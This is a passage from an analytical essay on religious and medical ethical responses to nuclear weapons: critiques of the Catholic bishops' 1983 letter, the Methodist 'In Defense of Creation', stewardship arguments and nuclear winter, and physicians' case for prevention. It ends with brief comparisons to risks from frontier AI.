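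Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, a long critique of the second draft, developed this into a charge that the bishops would make war more likely. It argued that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes about a country's will as well as its weapons. If the United States sincerely resolved never to use its arsenal, the Soviet Union would be tempted to make threats, risk conventional wars and eventually strike, and the temptation would grow the more sincere the resolution seemed. The bishops would therefore be undermining deterrence, which they had reluctantly admitted had no immediate substitute.

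The same essay objected that the draft made deterrence acceptable only while negotiations continued, which would let an unscrupulous opponent remove the moral basis for American deterrence just by refusing to talk. This objection has less force against the final text, where the bishops asked for "resolute determination" to pursue arms control, because a country can have that determination even if its opponent does not.

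The strongest critique of the final letter is probably Quinlan (1987), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*. Michael Quinlan was a British civil servant who had worked mainly in the Ministry of Defence. He thought that there were only three basic positions on nuclear weapons, each with a difficulty that would normally be enough to sink it:

- Use and possession are both always wrong. Anyone who holds this must explain why it is reasonable to leave the weapons to aggressors for the rest of history.
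- Some use could be right, so possession can be right. The difficulty is to show how a nuclear strike could ever be discriminate and proportionate.
- Use is always wrong, but possession can be right. Here the difficulty is how it can be legitimate, or effective, to maintain a force that nobody may ever use.

Quinlan argued that some use of nuclear weapons could be right. He read the bishops as saying that use was always wrong but possession acceptable for now. He thought this incoherent, since weapons deter only because someone might use them. A government need not have decided to use them, but it cannot have ruled it out. On his reading, the bishops wanted the West to renounce the use of its weapons and hoped that Soviet leaders would not believe it. They had also implied, without discussing it, that if conventional defence failed, the West must accept defeat by any aggressor, however cruel.

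Quinlan also disputed two of the bishops' premises. He argued that escalation depends on people's choices and does not continue by itself. He thought both sides would be appalled after the first nuclear explosions, and both would have well-protected forces in reserve, so neither would need to fire quickly for fear of losing them. He accepted that the risk of escalation would be grave, but argued that nobody could know escalation to be close to certain in every case.

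To examine proportionality, Quinlan imagined a tyranny that is trying to conquer other countries and can be stopped only by action that will unintentionally kill some civilians. Almost everyone would accept a hundred deaths, and almost nobody would accept a hundred million. The harm must become disproportionate somewhere between these numbers, at a level that depends partly on how bad the aggressor is. The Allies accepted many millions of deaths, including civilian deaths, to defeat Hitler, and most people think they were right. If a strike would stop the aggressor and keep the harm below the disproportionate level, Quinlan saw no reason to condemn it in advance. He excluded attacks aimed at the population itself.

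Some commentators, including people close to the drafting, answered the charge of incoherence by denying that the bishops had meant to condemn all use. The priest Bryan Hehir wrote approvingly of the letter's "purposeful ambiguity". If the bishops left open even a narrow possibility of legitimate use, the weapons are not a pure bluff. The text offers some support for this reading, since the bishops expressed "profound skepticism" about any use but elsewhere wrote only that they had ruled out "certain uses". Still, Quinlan seems right that this was a poor place to be ambiguous, because the moral case for deterrence depends on whether any use could be legitimate.

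The danger to deterrence from a promise never to use nuclear weapons is easy to overstate. Quinlan himself thought such a promise was unlikely to weaken deterrence decisively in the near future, because an aggressor might never feel able to trust it, but he worried about its effect over a long period. No American government has made this promise, so his prediction remains untested.

Quinlan's argument about proportionality shows that a nuclear strike could be justified in principle. It supports a force designed to do no more damage than the worst likely aggression would justify, but gives much less support to the American war plan that the bishops had examined, with its 40,000 identified targets. Quinlan also admitted that disproportionate harm was a harder problem for his view than escalation.

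Because the doctrine presumes against war, the burden of proof about escalation falls on whoever would use nuclear weapons. If nobody knows how likely catastrophe is, that is a good reason not to use them first, but a weaker reason to give up deterrence, since giving it up also has unknown risks.

### Whose judgment was it?

Critics also complained that the bishops were presenting political opinions with the authority of religion. Benestad did not object to bishops taking part in politics, but he found that their second draft mixed Catholic principles with support for a freeze, opposition to particular weapons and a view of the Soviet Union that he associated with the political left. Novak's group went further and divided moral questions into three spheres. It gave bishops supreme authority over the life of the spirit and a necessary role in teaching about the social order, but held that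 practical judgments about facts and policy normally belonged to individual Catholics acting on their own moral reasoning.

The final letter addressed part of this criticism. The bishops wrote that principles such as non-combatant immunity were binding, but that their own applications of those principles to particular cases deserved serious attention without being binding in conscience. This was close to what Benestad had asked for, though the bishops kept most of the recommendations he disliked.

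The stricter division proposed by Novak's group is hard to maintain. Applying proportionality requires estimating how many people will die. A writer in the Virginia Quarterly Review observed that an ethical argument in this debate may depend on what is technically feasible. A bishop who left every question of fact to others could say only that disproportionate attacks are wrong, which nobody disputes. Even the nuclear strategist Colin Gray, who was largely critical of the bishops, accepted that moral questions are relevant to security policy (Gray (1983), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Catholic Bishops*).

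### The case for rejecting deterrence

Pacifists thought the bishops had conceded too much. The bishops treated refusal of all violence as a legitimate choice for an individual Catholic but not for a government, which has a duty to defend its people. They reported that "many strong voices", including some bishops, had challenged deterrence. These critics argued that deterrence had never led to substantial disarmament, and that governments might use even conditional acceptance of it to justify building more weapons. Others had urged the bishops to condemn deterrence because an accident or a deliberate strike could quickly escalate beyond any moral purpose.

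The bishops replied that such a condemnation would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". This answer is weak because their own rejection of first use depends on the same kind of judgment. They could have said instead that giving up deterrence may replace one danger with another, whereas deciding not to start a nuclear war avoids the danger.

Novak also had critics who thought him too permissive. In *“Americanist” Permissivism*, a New Oxford Review reviewer allowed that some form of deterrence might prove moral, but not for Novak's reasons, which she called an embarrassment to believers in traditional morality. Another reply, Crisis Magazine's *We Won’t Because We Will*, accused him of "moral doublethink" in its subtitle.

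Three years after the Catholic letter, the United Methodist Council of Bishops went further than the Catholics had been willing to go. Its *In Defense of Creation* (1986) gave a "clear and unconditioned no" to any use of nuclear weapons, as Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* reported, and declared that deterrence could no longer have the churches' blessing, even temporarily. The title appeals to the doctrine of creation rather than just-war doctrine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bishops Prepare Anti-Nuke Letter*, the Methodist bishops were inspired by the Catholic example and, like the Catholics, took testimony from theologians, scientists, military experts and Reagan administration officials.

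Part of the Methodist bishops' reasoning was close to the Catholic position. They held that the unrelenting arms race had undermined the moral case for deterrence "even as an interim ethic" (Los Angeles Times (1986)). Krol had warned in 1979 that the Catholic Church would probably have to condemn possession if the hope of disarmament failed. Someone who accepted the Catholic conditions but judged that the superpowers had not met them could therefore reach much the same conclusion about deterrence as the Methodists. In 1986 the Catholic bishops set up a committee to consider whether possession was still permissible.

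The Methodist letter also met resistance when twelve of the roughly 75 Methodist members of Congress objected to the first draft because they thought the bishops had not adequately considered the Soviet threat. The bishops asked for a multilateral, verifiable freeze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops' Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*. A freeze leaves existing weapons in place, where they would presumably still deter. Condemning deterrence while planning a gradual way out of it is consistent, but the freeze makes the practical difference from the Catholic position smaller than the wording suggests.

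Both pacifist and just-war thinkers criticized the Methodist bishops' theology. The bishops claimed that the church must go beyond both positions. Stanley Hauerwas, a prominent pacifist theologian, rejected that claim, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses*. Ramsey, who had testified to the Catholic committee, wrote a critique from the just-war side, *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* (1988).

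### What the doctrine could decide

The Catholic and Methodist bishops, Quinlan and the Reagan administration all agreed that it was wrong to use nuclear weapons to destroy a population. This ruled out the most obvious way to threaten an enemy, and the administration had felt obliged to assure the bishops in writing about its targets. Just-war doctrine did not settle whether a small nuclear strike could ever be justified, whether a government may keep a threat that it must not carry out, or whether a freeze was the best policy. The answers depend on how wars escalate, what the Soviet Union would have done and what deters an attacker, and people who agreed on the doctrine's tests disagreed about all three.

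Just-war doctrine was easy to apply to nuclear weapons because it is used to judge acts, intentions and harm to victims, all of which can be identified in a nuclear attack. Someone chooses a target, someone gives the order, and the people who will die live in a known place. Governments' written plans recorded what they meant to hit, which made their intentions easier to establish than usual.

The doctrine offers much less guidance on a catastrophe that nobody chose. The bishops worried about computer errors and accidental detonations, but an accident involves no intention to judge, so they could only weigh it as a risk under proportionality. A church could apply the same tests fairly directly to someone who deliberately used an AI system to kill civilians, but with loss of human control it would face the same difficulty that the bishops had with accidents.

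## Stewardship of creation and the power to end it

Just-war doctrine concerns what people intend to do, so the Catholic bishops found it hard to apply to a nuclear war that began by accident. Stewardship is easier to apply because, under it, humans are trustees of God's world who are responsible for carelessness as well as malice. In the 1980s several churches used this belief to argue that no government had the right to put all of creation at risk, whatever its reasons for fighting.

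### The argument from trust

The belief rests mainly on three passages in the Hebrew Bible, which Jews and Christians share. In Genesis 1, God calls the light, the seas and the animals good before creating people, then gives humans "dominion" over other living things. In Genesis 2, God puts the first man in a garden "to till it and keep it", and the Hebrew verb for "keep" can also mean to guard. Psalm 24 begins with the statement that the earth and everything in it belong to the Lord. Read alongside the other two passages, "dominion" looks more like a manager's temporary authority over someone else's property than the ownership it could mean on its own.

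Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument has four premises:

1. The world belongs to God.
2. Humans hold it in trust.
3. A trustee may not destroy what the owner has entrusted to him.
4. Nuclear war could destroy the world.

It follows that humans may not fight a nuclear war that would destroy the world. But the fourth premise is only that a war *could* do so, and a general might reply that his war probably would not. Ruling out that war too requires a further premise, that a trustee may not gamble with the whole estate. Most people would accept this for a trustee managing an orphan's money, and it seems at least as reasonable when the estate is the world.

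The just-war rule of discrimination protects civilians from deliberate attack. Stewardship adds duties concerning people not yet born, whales and forests, which the rule does not cover because they cannot be targets. These duties apply even in a just war. A country that fights in self-defence and aims only at soldiers still has no right to ruin a world that does not belong to it.

The stewardship argument is less useful for judging smaller harms. Every mine and motorway damages creation, and people have to permit some damage in order to live, so the argument leads to a clear conclusion only when the damage is close to total. It also does not settle the dispute over deterrence, because someone who believes that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear war can claim to be protecting creation by keeping the weapons.

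### How the churches used it

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops used the argument briefly but prominently in its 1983 letter. The bishops wrote that people of faith now had to read Genesis "with a new awareness". They reasoned that every sin sets the creature against the creator, and that the superpowers could now threaten "even the created order itself". Their summary describes the present generation as the first since Genesis with the power to threaten that order. They made a stronger claim in the conclusion, writing that this generation could "virtually destroy God's creation".

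The bishops quoted a declaration for scientific support, which representatives of national science academies issued in September 1982 at a meeting convened by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The scientists warned that large-scale use of nuclear weapons could trigger "major and irreversible ecological and genetic changes" whose limits nobody could predict. Still, the bishops based their detailed judgments about targets and first use on the just-war tests. The letter would have been less urgent without the passages on creation, but its policy recommendations would probably have been the same.

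In 1948, at its first assembly, the World Council of Churches, a worldwide body of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, called war with atomic weapons "a sin against God and a degradation of man" (World Council of Churches). At its sixth assembly, in Vancouver in the summer of 1983, it declared that producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as using them, was a crime against humanity. Fewer than five of the 835 delegates opposed the statement (Spencer, 1983, *Churches protest arms race*). Delegates from the Third World had worried that the rich countries' fear of nuclear war would draw attention away from human rights and social justice, and the assembly decided to work on those issues as well as the nuclear threat.

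The assembly spoke of "our world, God's world", but "crime against humanity" is a legal term for crimes whose victims are people. The assembly addressed creation more directly in a separate decision, which called on member churches to commit themselves to justice, peace and the integrity of creation. *The Ecumenical Assembly for Justice, Peace and the Integrity of Creation* (Falcke, 2004) credits this decision partly to East German delegates, of whom Falcke was one. The theme of creation was also absent when the United Church of Canada affirmed the nuclear statement the next year. *Confessing Our Faith in a Nuclear Age* (1984) cited threats to peace and survival and the church's earlier policy that the arms race "runs counter to the gospel".

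The United Methodist bishops based their case on creation. They presented the world as a sacred gift that people should receive and nurture with respect (UM News' *Council of Bishops Adopt God’s Renewed Creation*), and they wrote their longer study document "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter" (Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops’ “In Defense of Creation”*). They rejected any use of nuclear weapons, so unlike the Catholics, they did not need to ask which targets might be lawful.

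One of the project's chairmen said the Methodist documents were not meant to reflect a church consensus (Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*), but the Los Angeles Times reported that the regional conferences endorsed the letter overwhelmingly. The letter may have had less effect on ordinary congregations. The bishops had asked churches at every level to support full-time peace work. When a theologian spoke to a Methodist congregation in Des Moines 25 years later, some older members remembered the document but knew of no significant follow-up.

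Stewardship is weaker evidence of fit than just-war doctrine, because churches had seldom applied it. The texts are ancient, but Vischer (1993) says the churches were late to discuss creation with one another, having concentrated on what the gospel demanded of human beings and on the disputes that divided the churches. He traces the change to an address by the theologian Joseph Sittler at the World Council's 1961 assembly, and the Council began to discuss a "sustainable society" only in 1974. In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967), the historian Lynn White argued that the Christian idea of dominion was partly to blame for damage to nature. His argument gave churches a reason to stress the duty to care for it.

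In 1983 churches had a teaching on stewardship of creation that almost nobody disputed, but they had rarely used it to forbid anything. Fear of nuclear war may have done as much to make stewardship prominent as stewardship did to turn churches against nuclear war. Some opposition didn't rely on stewardship at all. In *Nuclear Arms* (1984), the Baptist World Alliance urged a verifiable freeze because of international tension, the cost of armaments and the threat of "nuclear annihilation of humanity".

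### Nuclear winter

Until late 1983, the fourth premise rested mostly on blast, fallout and possible damage to the ozone layer. These could kill enormous numbers of people, but it was hard to show that they would ruin the earth far from the fighting. Five American scientists, including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan, then supplied a mechanism for such damage in *Nuclear Winter* (*Science*, December 1983).

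They assumed a certain war, estimated how much dust the explosions and how much smoke the fires would send up, calculated how long the particles would stay in the air, and worked out how much sunlight would reach the ground. In many of their simulations of wars with several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the superpowers' arsenals, could produce months of freezing weather if it burned major cities. In a companion article, biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

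Advocates of stewardship could now argue that the danger did not depend on anyone wanting to destroy the world. A government that aimed at enemy cities, or even at military sites near them, might still starve countries that had no part in the war. But the Catholic bishops and the Vancouver assembly had both voted before Sagan and his colleagues presented their results that autumn, so the studies can't explain those votes. Only the Methodist bishops took nuclear winter into account when they wrote.

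The crude 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no seasons, no winds to carry smoke unevenly and no oceans to release stored heat. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable, but still expected serious damage to farming. The article appeared that summer, just after the Methodist bishops approved their letter.

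Later work has moved in more than one direction. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Robock, Oman and Stenchikov assumed that a full-scale war would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. In their simulation, average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C below normal after ten years. In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

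In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and got a very different result. They simulated the fires directly and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the world much. Robock's group disputed their assumptions about how much fuel a city contains. The two groups disagree mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and no experiment can fully settle either question.

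The premise that nuclear war could destroy creation is too strong if taken literally. The earth would remain, most kinds of life would probably survive, and the climate would eventually recover. It is much easier to defend the weaker premise that a large nuclear war could kill much of humanity and do lasting damage to other species. That also seems to be enough for the stewardship argument, since stewards who ruin most of what was entrusted to them have failed in their duty even if some of it survives.

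### Has God promised to prevent it?

Some believers reject the fourth premise on religious grounds. After the flood in Genesis, God promises never again to destroy all living things as he has done, and says that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter will not cease while the earth remains. They argue that if God keeps his promises, humans cannot end the world or cause a nuclear winter that stops harvests everywhere.

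The theologian Gordon Kaufman thought this kind of confidence was dangerous. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he argued that the nuclear age had created a situation the biblical writers never faced. They imagined the end of history as God's act, fulfilling God's purposes, whereas a nuclear war would be a human act that fulfilled nothing. In his view, people who trust an all-powerful God to prevent the war and people who would accept it as God's will both hand over a responsibility that is theirs. He concluded that theologians must rebuild the idea of God. He proposed that "God" should stand for the evolutionary and historical forces that brought humans into being and sustain them, instead of a king who rules the world from outside.

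Kaufman's diagnosis is more persuasive than his remedy, at least for churches. Few congregations would give up their belief in an all-powerful God to oppose a weapon, and a cause that required a church to transform its teaching would fit its mission very poorly. The Catholic bishops gave a more traditional answer. They wrote that Christ respects human freedom, so he "does not solve our problems" but gives people the strength to take responsibility for creation. On this view God is all-powerful but does not usually stop people from doing terrible things. People who remembered the Second World War already had reason to believe that God does not usually intervene.

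After the Church of England's synod debated nuclear weapons in February 1983, the Anglican theologian John Austin Baker insisted in *Theology and Nuclear Weapons* that belief in God's providence was "not vacuous". But he warned that Christians could be in a better frame of mind to think and still be "no nearer knowing what to think".

Even if the promise in Genesis guarantees that some people will always survive, it does not protect any particular city or nation. A believer who relies on it can deny that nuclear war would end the human race, but has no grounds for expecting that such a war will not happen. The promise also does not weaken the just-war case against destroying cities.

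### Has prophecy foretold it?

Christians who expected such a war raised a different objection. Many American evangelicals believed in dispensationalism, a scheme of prophecy that Hal Lindsey popularised in his bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). In this scheme, Christ first takes believers out of the world. Seven years of disaster follow, ending in the battle of Armageddon, which Lindsey described as fought with modern weapons, including nuclear ones. Then Christ returns and reigns for a thousand years. If God has fixed these events, working to prevent the war looks futile or even impious, and the church should spend its time saving souls.

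This version also includes the earlier objection, because in it Christ returns before the fighting kills everyone. A dispensationalist can therefore expect nuclear war and still deny that it will end humanity.

The simplest reply is that a prophecy can predict an act without telling anyone to commit it. In the Gospels, Jesus foretells Judas's betrayal and still condemns him for it. Some biblical prophecies can also be averted. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. Jesus also tells his followers that nobody knows the day or hour of the end, so even someone sure that a final war is coming cannot know that the next war will be that one. Ronald Reagan, whose interest in Armageddon had alarmed his critics, said much the same in a presidential debate in October 1984. He said that Armageddon might be a thousand years away or the day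 after tomorrow, and that he had never thought the country should plan by it.

Prominent evangelicals apparently saw no conflict between expecting Christ's return and opposing nuclear weapons. Billy Graham had preached the Second Coming for decades, and by 1979 he was calling for the destruction of all nuclear weapons. Ron Sider and Richard Taylor, in *Nuclear Holocaust and Christian Hope* (1982), urged Christians to reject the weapons and proposed non-violent national defence instead. In a 2004 document quoted in the United Methodist Church's *Book of Resolutions*, the Methodist bishops wrote that they did not expect full reconciliation between peoples before God's final act, but that Christians must be peacemakers "until our Lord comes".

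These replies show that belief in prophecy is compatible with work against nuclear war. They are less likely to persuade someone who thinks that a church should not lobby governments at all, since that view does not depend on prophecy.

At a World Council meeting in Seoul in 1990, Sider welcomed the attention to the environment but faulted the delegates for failing to affirm humanity's unique status in creation (Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Welcomed, but Not Their Theology* (1990)). He had a point, even outside evangelical theology, because it is hard to see why humans should be the trustees of creation if they are just one species among others.

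### What the argument requires of a threat

The first three premises are not specific to nuclear weapons, so a church can apply them to any danger that satisfies a version of the fourth. That version requires a credible path from what people are doing to the destruction of much of the created world. A bare possibility is not enough, or stewards would have to forbid almost everything. The damage must also be irreversible, since a steward can repair a smaller loss.

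Finally, the destruction must result from human choice. An asteroid could end human life without anyone breaking a trust, but even a nuclear war started by a faulty radar would break one, because people chose to build the weapons and keep them ready to fire. The Methodist bishops insisted that this choice mattered. Sojourners reported that they saw the arms race as fundamentally a crisis of human community, not a question of technology, and that they dismissed Reagan's missile defence plan as a "technical fix".

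*Bishops updating 'In Defense of Creation' document* (Green, 2007) reports that the same bishops were drafting a successor to "In Defense of Creation" that also dealt with environmental degradation, global warming, poverty and disease. Global warming fits their argument fairly well, since people cause it, some of the losses are permanent, and scientists can trace how human activity leads to those losses. For loss of control over frontier AI, human choice is easy to establish because companies decide to build the systems, and human extinction would be irreversible. A church would have more trouble showing a credible path from building the systems to extinction, because it would have to rely on experts who disagree.

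## Medicine's duty to prevent what it cannot treat

Churches that appealed to stewardship had to rely on other people's science. Doctors could speak about nuclear war from their own knowledge of burns, fractures and radiation sickness. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Doctors have a duty to protect life and health.
2. A nuclear war would injure far more people than any health system could treat.
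3. Where treatment is impossible, the only medical response is primary prevention, which here means stopping the war from happening.
4. So preventing nuclear war is medical work.

Few doctors disputed the first step. The fourth caused the most trouble, because someone could accept it and still doubt that doctors know how to prevent a war or that disarmament is the way to do it.

### From Boston in 1962 to the College in 1982

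The founders of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) found almost nothing in print about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city's people and hospitals, so they wrote their own papers, which the New England Journal of Medicine published on 31 May 1962. According to Miller (2018), in *Chain Reactions*, the papers described a hypothetical attack in which a 20-megaton bomb exploded at ground level in Boston and an 8-megaton bomb exploded at an air base about 20 miles away. Of the metropolitan area's 3.3 to 3.7 million people, about two million would die immediately from blast and heat, and another million would need medical care. Even deep blast shelters would collapse within four miles of the Boston explosion, where most of the area's doctors and hospitals were.

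In one of the papers, Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Bernard Lown asked what the surviving doctors could do. They expected patients to ask for euthanasia on a scale no doctor had ever faced, and found no easy answer in the Hippocratic Oath or the American Medical Association's code of ethics. They concluded that physicians must explore "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

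The main objection to this argument was raised before the papers were published. According to Alexander, members of the journal's editorial board strongly opposed publication because they considered nuclear weapons a political issue, not a medical one. The editor, Joseph Garland, published the papers anyway. In an accompanying editorial, he called prevention the physician's most important function, but he also said that preventing a nuclear catastrophe was everyone's concern. The Defense Department seems to have doubted the authors' competence less than the board did, at least on injuries, since it asked them to help define the medical problems of a nuclear attack.

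Doctors returned to the argument when the arms race sped up again. In 1980 Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, published "Preventing the Last Epidemic" in the American Medical Association's journal. In March 1981, in the journal that had published the 1962 papers, Lown and three colleagues urged doctors to lead an international effort against the arms race. They pointed out that people respect doctors as teachers and that doctors are used to explaining complicated science to patients.

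That month 73 physicians from 12 countries attended the first congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Lown (1981) argued in *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* that doctors could make a difference by alerting other doctors and educating their communities, because "only an aroused and informed citizenry can change the course of events".

*Final epidemic*, a collection from symposia held by PSR and another group, treated nuclear war as a preventable disease and grouped its chapters under Symptoms, Causes, Pathogenesis, Prognosis and Treatment. Fourteen scientists who met in October 1981 under the president of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences gave the clearest statement of the principle behind this comparison. Coleman (1982), in *The Hospital Response*, quotes their rule that "attention must be turned to prevention" wherever treatment doesn't work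 or costs too much. The scientists thought both conditions applied to nuclear war.

The reasoning was twenty years old when the American College of Physicians adopted its paper in April 1982. The College added some new figures and the authority of a large, rather cautious professional body.

### The figures for Detroit

The College took its main example from a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency had helped with the study, so nobody could easily dismiss its figures as the work of peace campaigners. A one-megaton weapon exploding in central Detroit would destroy property over 70 square miles, kill 250,000 people and injure 500,000. Of the 18,000 hospital beds in and around the city, no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged. The College concluded that hospitals could take only 1 percent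 of the injured.

The last figure is 5,000 divided by 500,000, so it assumes that every surviving bed is empty and staffed. In practice, patients would already occupy many of them. Even if every hospital survived, the 18,000 beds would hold fewer than 4 percent of the injured. The shortage would come mainly from the number of casualties, and the damage to hospitals would make it worse.

Doctors would be scarce too, because they tend to work in city centres, as the casualties among Hiroshima's doctors and nurses had shown. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982), a paper in the Journal of Family Practice, noted that few hospitals with x-ray facilities would be left for the doctors who survived.

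The College cited a case from Hiatt to show what treating one of the worst injuries involves. A 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body received 501 units of blood products in a special burn unit: 281 of plasma, 147 of red blood cells, 37 of platelets and 36 of serum albumin. Surgeons operated on him six times, but he died on the thirty-third day.

The College expected a single explosion to cause tens of thousands of similar burns. Ten thousand patients like this man would need about five million units of blood products, nearly 1.5 million of them red cells. His case is extreme, and many of Detroit's half a million injured would have had broken bones or cuts that a working hospital could treat. But his case shows that adding beds would not have solved the problem.

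But a single bomb on Detroit would have left the rest of the country's hospitals standing, and the United States had more than a million hospital beds at the time. In principle, other cities could have taken many of the injured.

Later work suggests that this would have helped much less than the number of beds implies. Forrow, Blair and colleagues (1998), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, counted only 1,708 burn-unit beds in the whole country, most of them already occupied. They also cited the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, which injured about 35,000 people. Outside medical help was slow to arrive even though no radiation was involved.

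So if one bomb hit one city, most of the badly injured would not get adequate care, though some treatment would be possible. In a large war, with dozens of cities as badly damaged as Detroit, there would be hardly anywhere to send patients, and the claim that treatment would be impossible looks right. The College also treated scale as decisive, since in the same paper it urged doctors to train for radiation accidents, where preparation could do some good, but called medical planning for nuclear war futile.

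The third step, that prevention is the only medical response, can't be literally true, because doctors who survived a nuclear war would still have a duty to treat whomever they could. The College's claim makes better sense as advice on what to do before a war.

Like disarmament, evacuating a city before an attack would be primary prevention, because the people who left would not be burned. Lown thought evacuation was hopeless. Boston's plan told residents to drive north, and in The Harvard Crimson's *Prevention When There Is No Cure* he asked why they shouldn't go east, south or west, since nobody could tell where the wind would carry the fallout. He also argued that an enemy might mistake an evacuation for preparations to strike first, so the government would have to wait until the last minute. Doctors could take scientific advice about fallout, but his claim about the enemy's reaction was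 a judgment about strategy.

### From prevention to disarmament

Doctors had no cure for smallpox, so they vaccinated people, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. That campaign fits the third step of the argument. Doctors knew that vaccination worked, and giving a vaccine is a medical act. But the doctors who opposed nuclear war had no tested way to prevent one, nor did anyone else, and prevention is mostly the work of governments.

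Readers of the New England Journal of Medicine raised this problem within months of the 1981 article by Lown and his colleagues. One letter in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Physician* (Wells, Kersten and colleagues) expressed doubt that doctors had more interest or expertise in the matter than anyone else, and that even if they had, "one wonders in which direction physicians should lead". The second point is more serious, because a doctor can be an expert on radiation burns without knowing whether a new missile makes war more or less likely.

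Supporters of deterrence could also use the medical argument. If the threat of retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking, then deterrence was primary prevention, and doctors who weakened it were endangering their patients. The Defense Department observed at the time that nobody had used nuclear weapons in the almost forty years since 1945, despite hundreds of conflicts. This is some evidence for deterrence, but it is hard to know how much, because a dangerous system can last a long time through luck. Forrow and colleagues describe false alarms in 1979 and 1980, when human error and faulty computer chips caused American warning systems to indicate a massive Soviet attack.

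The study of burns cannot settle this dispute, yet doctors often wrote as if it could. The College's paper mentions, almost in passing, that technical changes had produced weapons "more likely to provoke than to deter nuclear war". Lown, in *Physicians Must Confront the Increasing Threat of Nuclear War* (online 2012), wrote that an "objective assessment" found no vital national interest that would justify a nuclear war. Both claims may be true, and the Catholic bishops made similar ones. But the bishops had questioned two former defence secretaries first, and they admitted that people of good will could disagree with some of their conclusions.

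The comparison with disease probably encouraged this overconfidence. Unlike a virus, an opposing government may misread a country's motives or take advantage of its restraint, so a remedy that looks obviously safe for one side can be dangerous in practice.

Christine Cassel, a physician, and Andrew Jameton, a philosopher, defended the doctors in "Medical Responsibility and Thermonuclear War" (1982), published in the same volume of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* as the College's paper. They argued that helping to prevent nuclear war was part of a physician's professional responsibility. Medicine's history offers good support for this position. Doctors campaigned for sewers and seat belts even though they were not engineers, and the College quoted the nineteenth-century pathologist Rudolf Virchow, who said that medicine must enter political life to achieve its great ends.

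The argument from prevention is a good answer to anyone who thinks a political question cannot also be a medical one, but it is less helpful in choosing a policy. Doctors who wanted seat belts could compare injuries among people who did and did not wear them, but nobody could compare a world that had adopted the nuclear freeze with one that had not.

One reply is that doctors can confine themselves to the consequences of nuclear war and let the public choose the remedy. IPPNW's 1985 Nobel lecture (The Nobel Prize, *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*) called warning people a "professional duty" and compared it with telling a sick smoker that his habit might kill him. The radiologist Herbert Abrams, one of Lown's co-authors in 1981, added observations on informed consent to his summary of a symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war (Abrams 1986, *Summary and Perspective*).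 Informed consent requires a doctor to explain the risks of a treatment before the patient agrees to it. By analogy, citizens can't really accept the risks of a nuclear strategy if nobody has told them what a nuclear explosion does to people.

This more modest role stays within what doctors know, and it is close to what the American Medical Association accepted in 1981 when it committed itself to education. But a warning without a remedy may not change much, because neither superpower could end the danger alone, the way a smoker can quit on his own.

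The College's call for talks on mutual disarmament was also modest. A supporter of deterrence could accept it, since the weapons would stay in place until both sides agreed to remove them. The objection about expertise applies much more strongly to doctors who endorsed the freeze or opposed particular missiles.

Doctors can also respond by working with people who have the expertise they lack. Forrow and colleagues included doctors, among them Cassel, and specialists in nuclear weapons and arms control. They calculated that if an accidental launch from one Russian submarine sent 48 warheads to eight American urban areas, the resulting fires would kill about 6.8 million people. They recommended an agreement with Russia to take all nuclear missiles off high alert. Someone who believes in deterrence could accept this, because each country could still retaliate, only more slowly. Working with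 specialists was a much better way to get from prevention to policy than relying on doctors' prestige, although readers still had to trust the specialists' judgment about which accidents were likely.

The doctors' argument would apply well to some AI risks. If someone used an AI system to help design a pathogen, doctors could estimate how many patients would need intensive care and how few beds there were, much as the College did for Detroit. The argument is harder to apply to loss of human control over AI, because there is no particular injury to count. Doctors would have to rely on other experts' judgment about the danger as well as the remedy.

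### The Pentagon's request for hospital beds

In the early 1980s hospitals had to decide what the duty of prevention meant in practice. Under the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, the Pentagon wanted civilian hospitals to commit 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas, in addition to the 18,000 in its own medical facilities. Coleman, a Catholic priest who taught moral theology, quotes the standard agreement. If the president declared a national emergency, a hospital would provide 50 to 80 beds, and the Pentagon would pay the hospital's regular charges. The hospital would also take part in a yearly exercise.

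The plan had problems unrelated to nuclear war. *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found several basic faults in the study behind it. The auditors didn't object to the plan's purpose, however, and in *The Congress Should Mandate Formation of a Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System* they proposed a broader system that would also use Veterans Administration hospitals.

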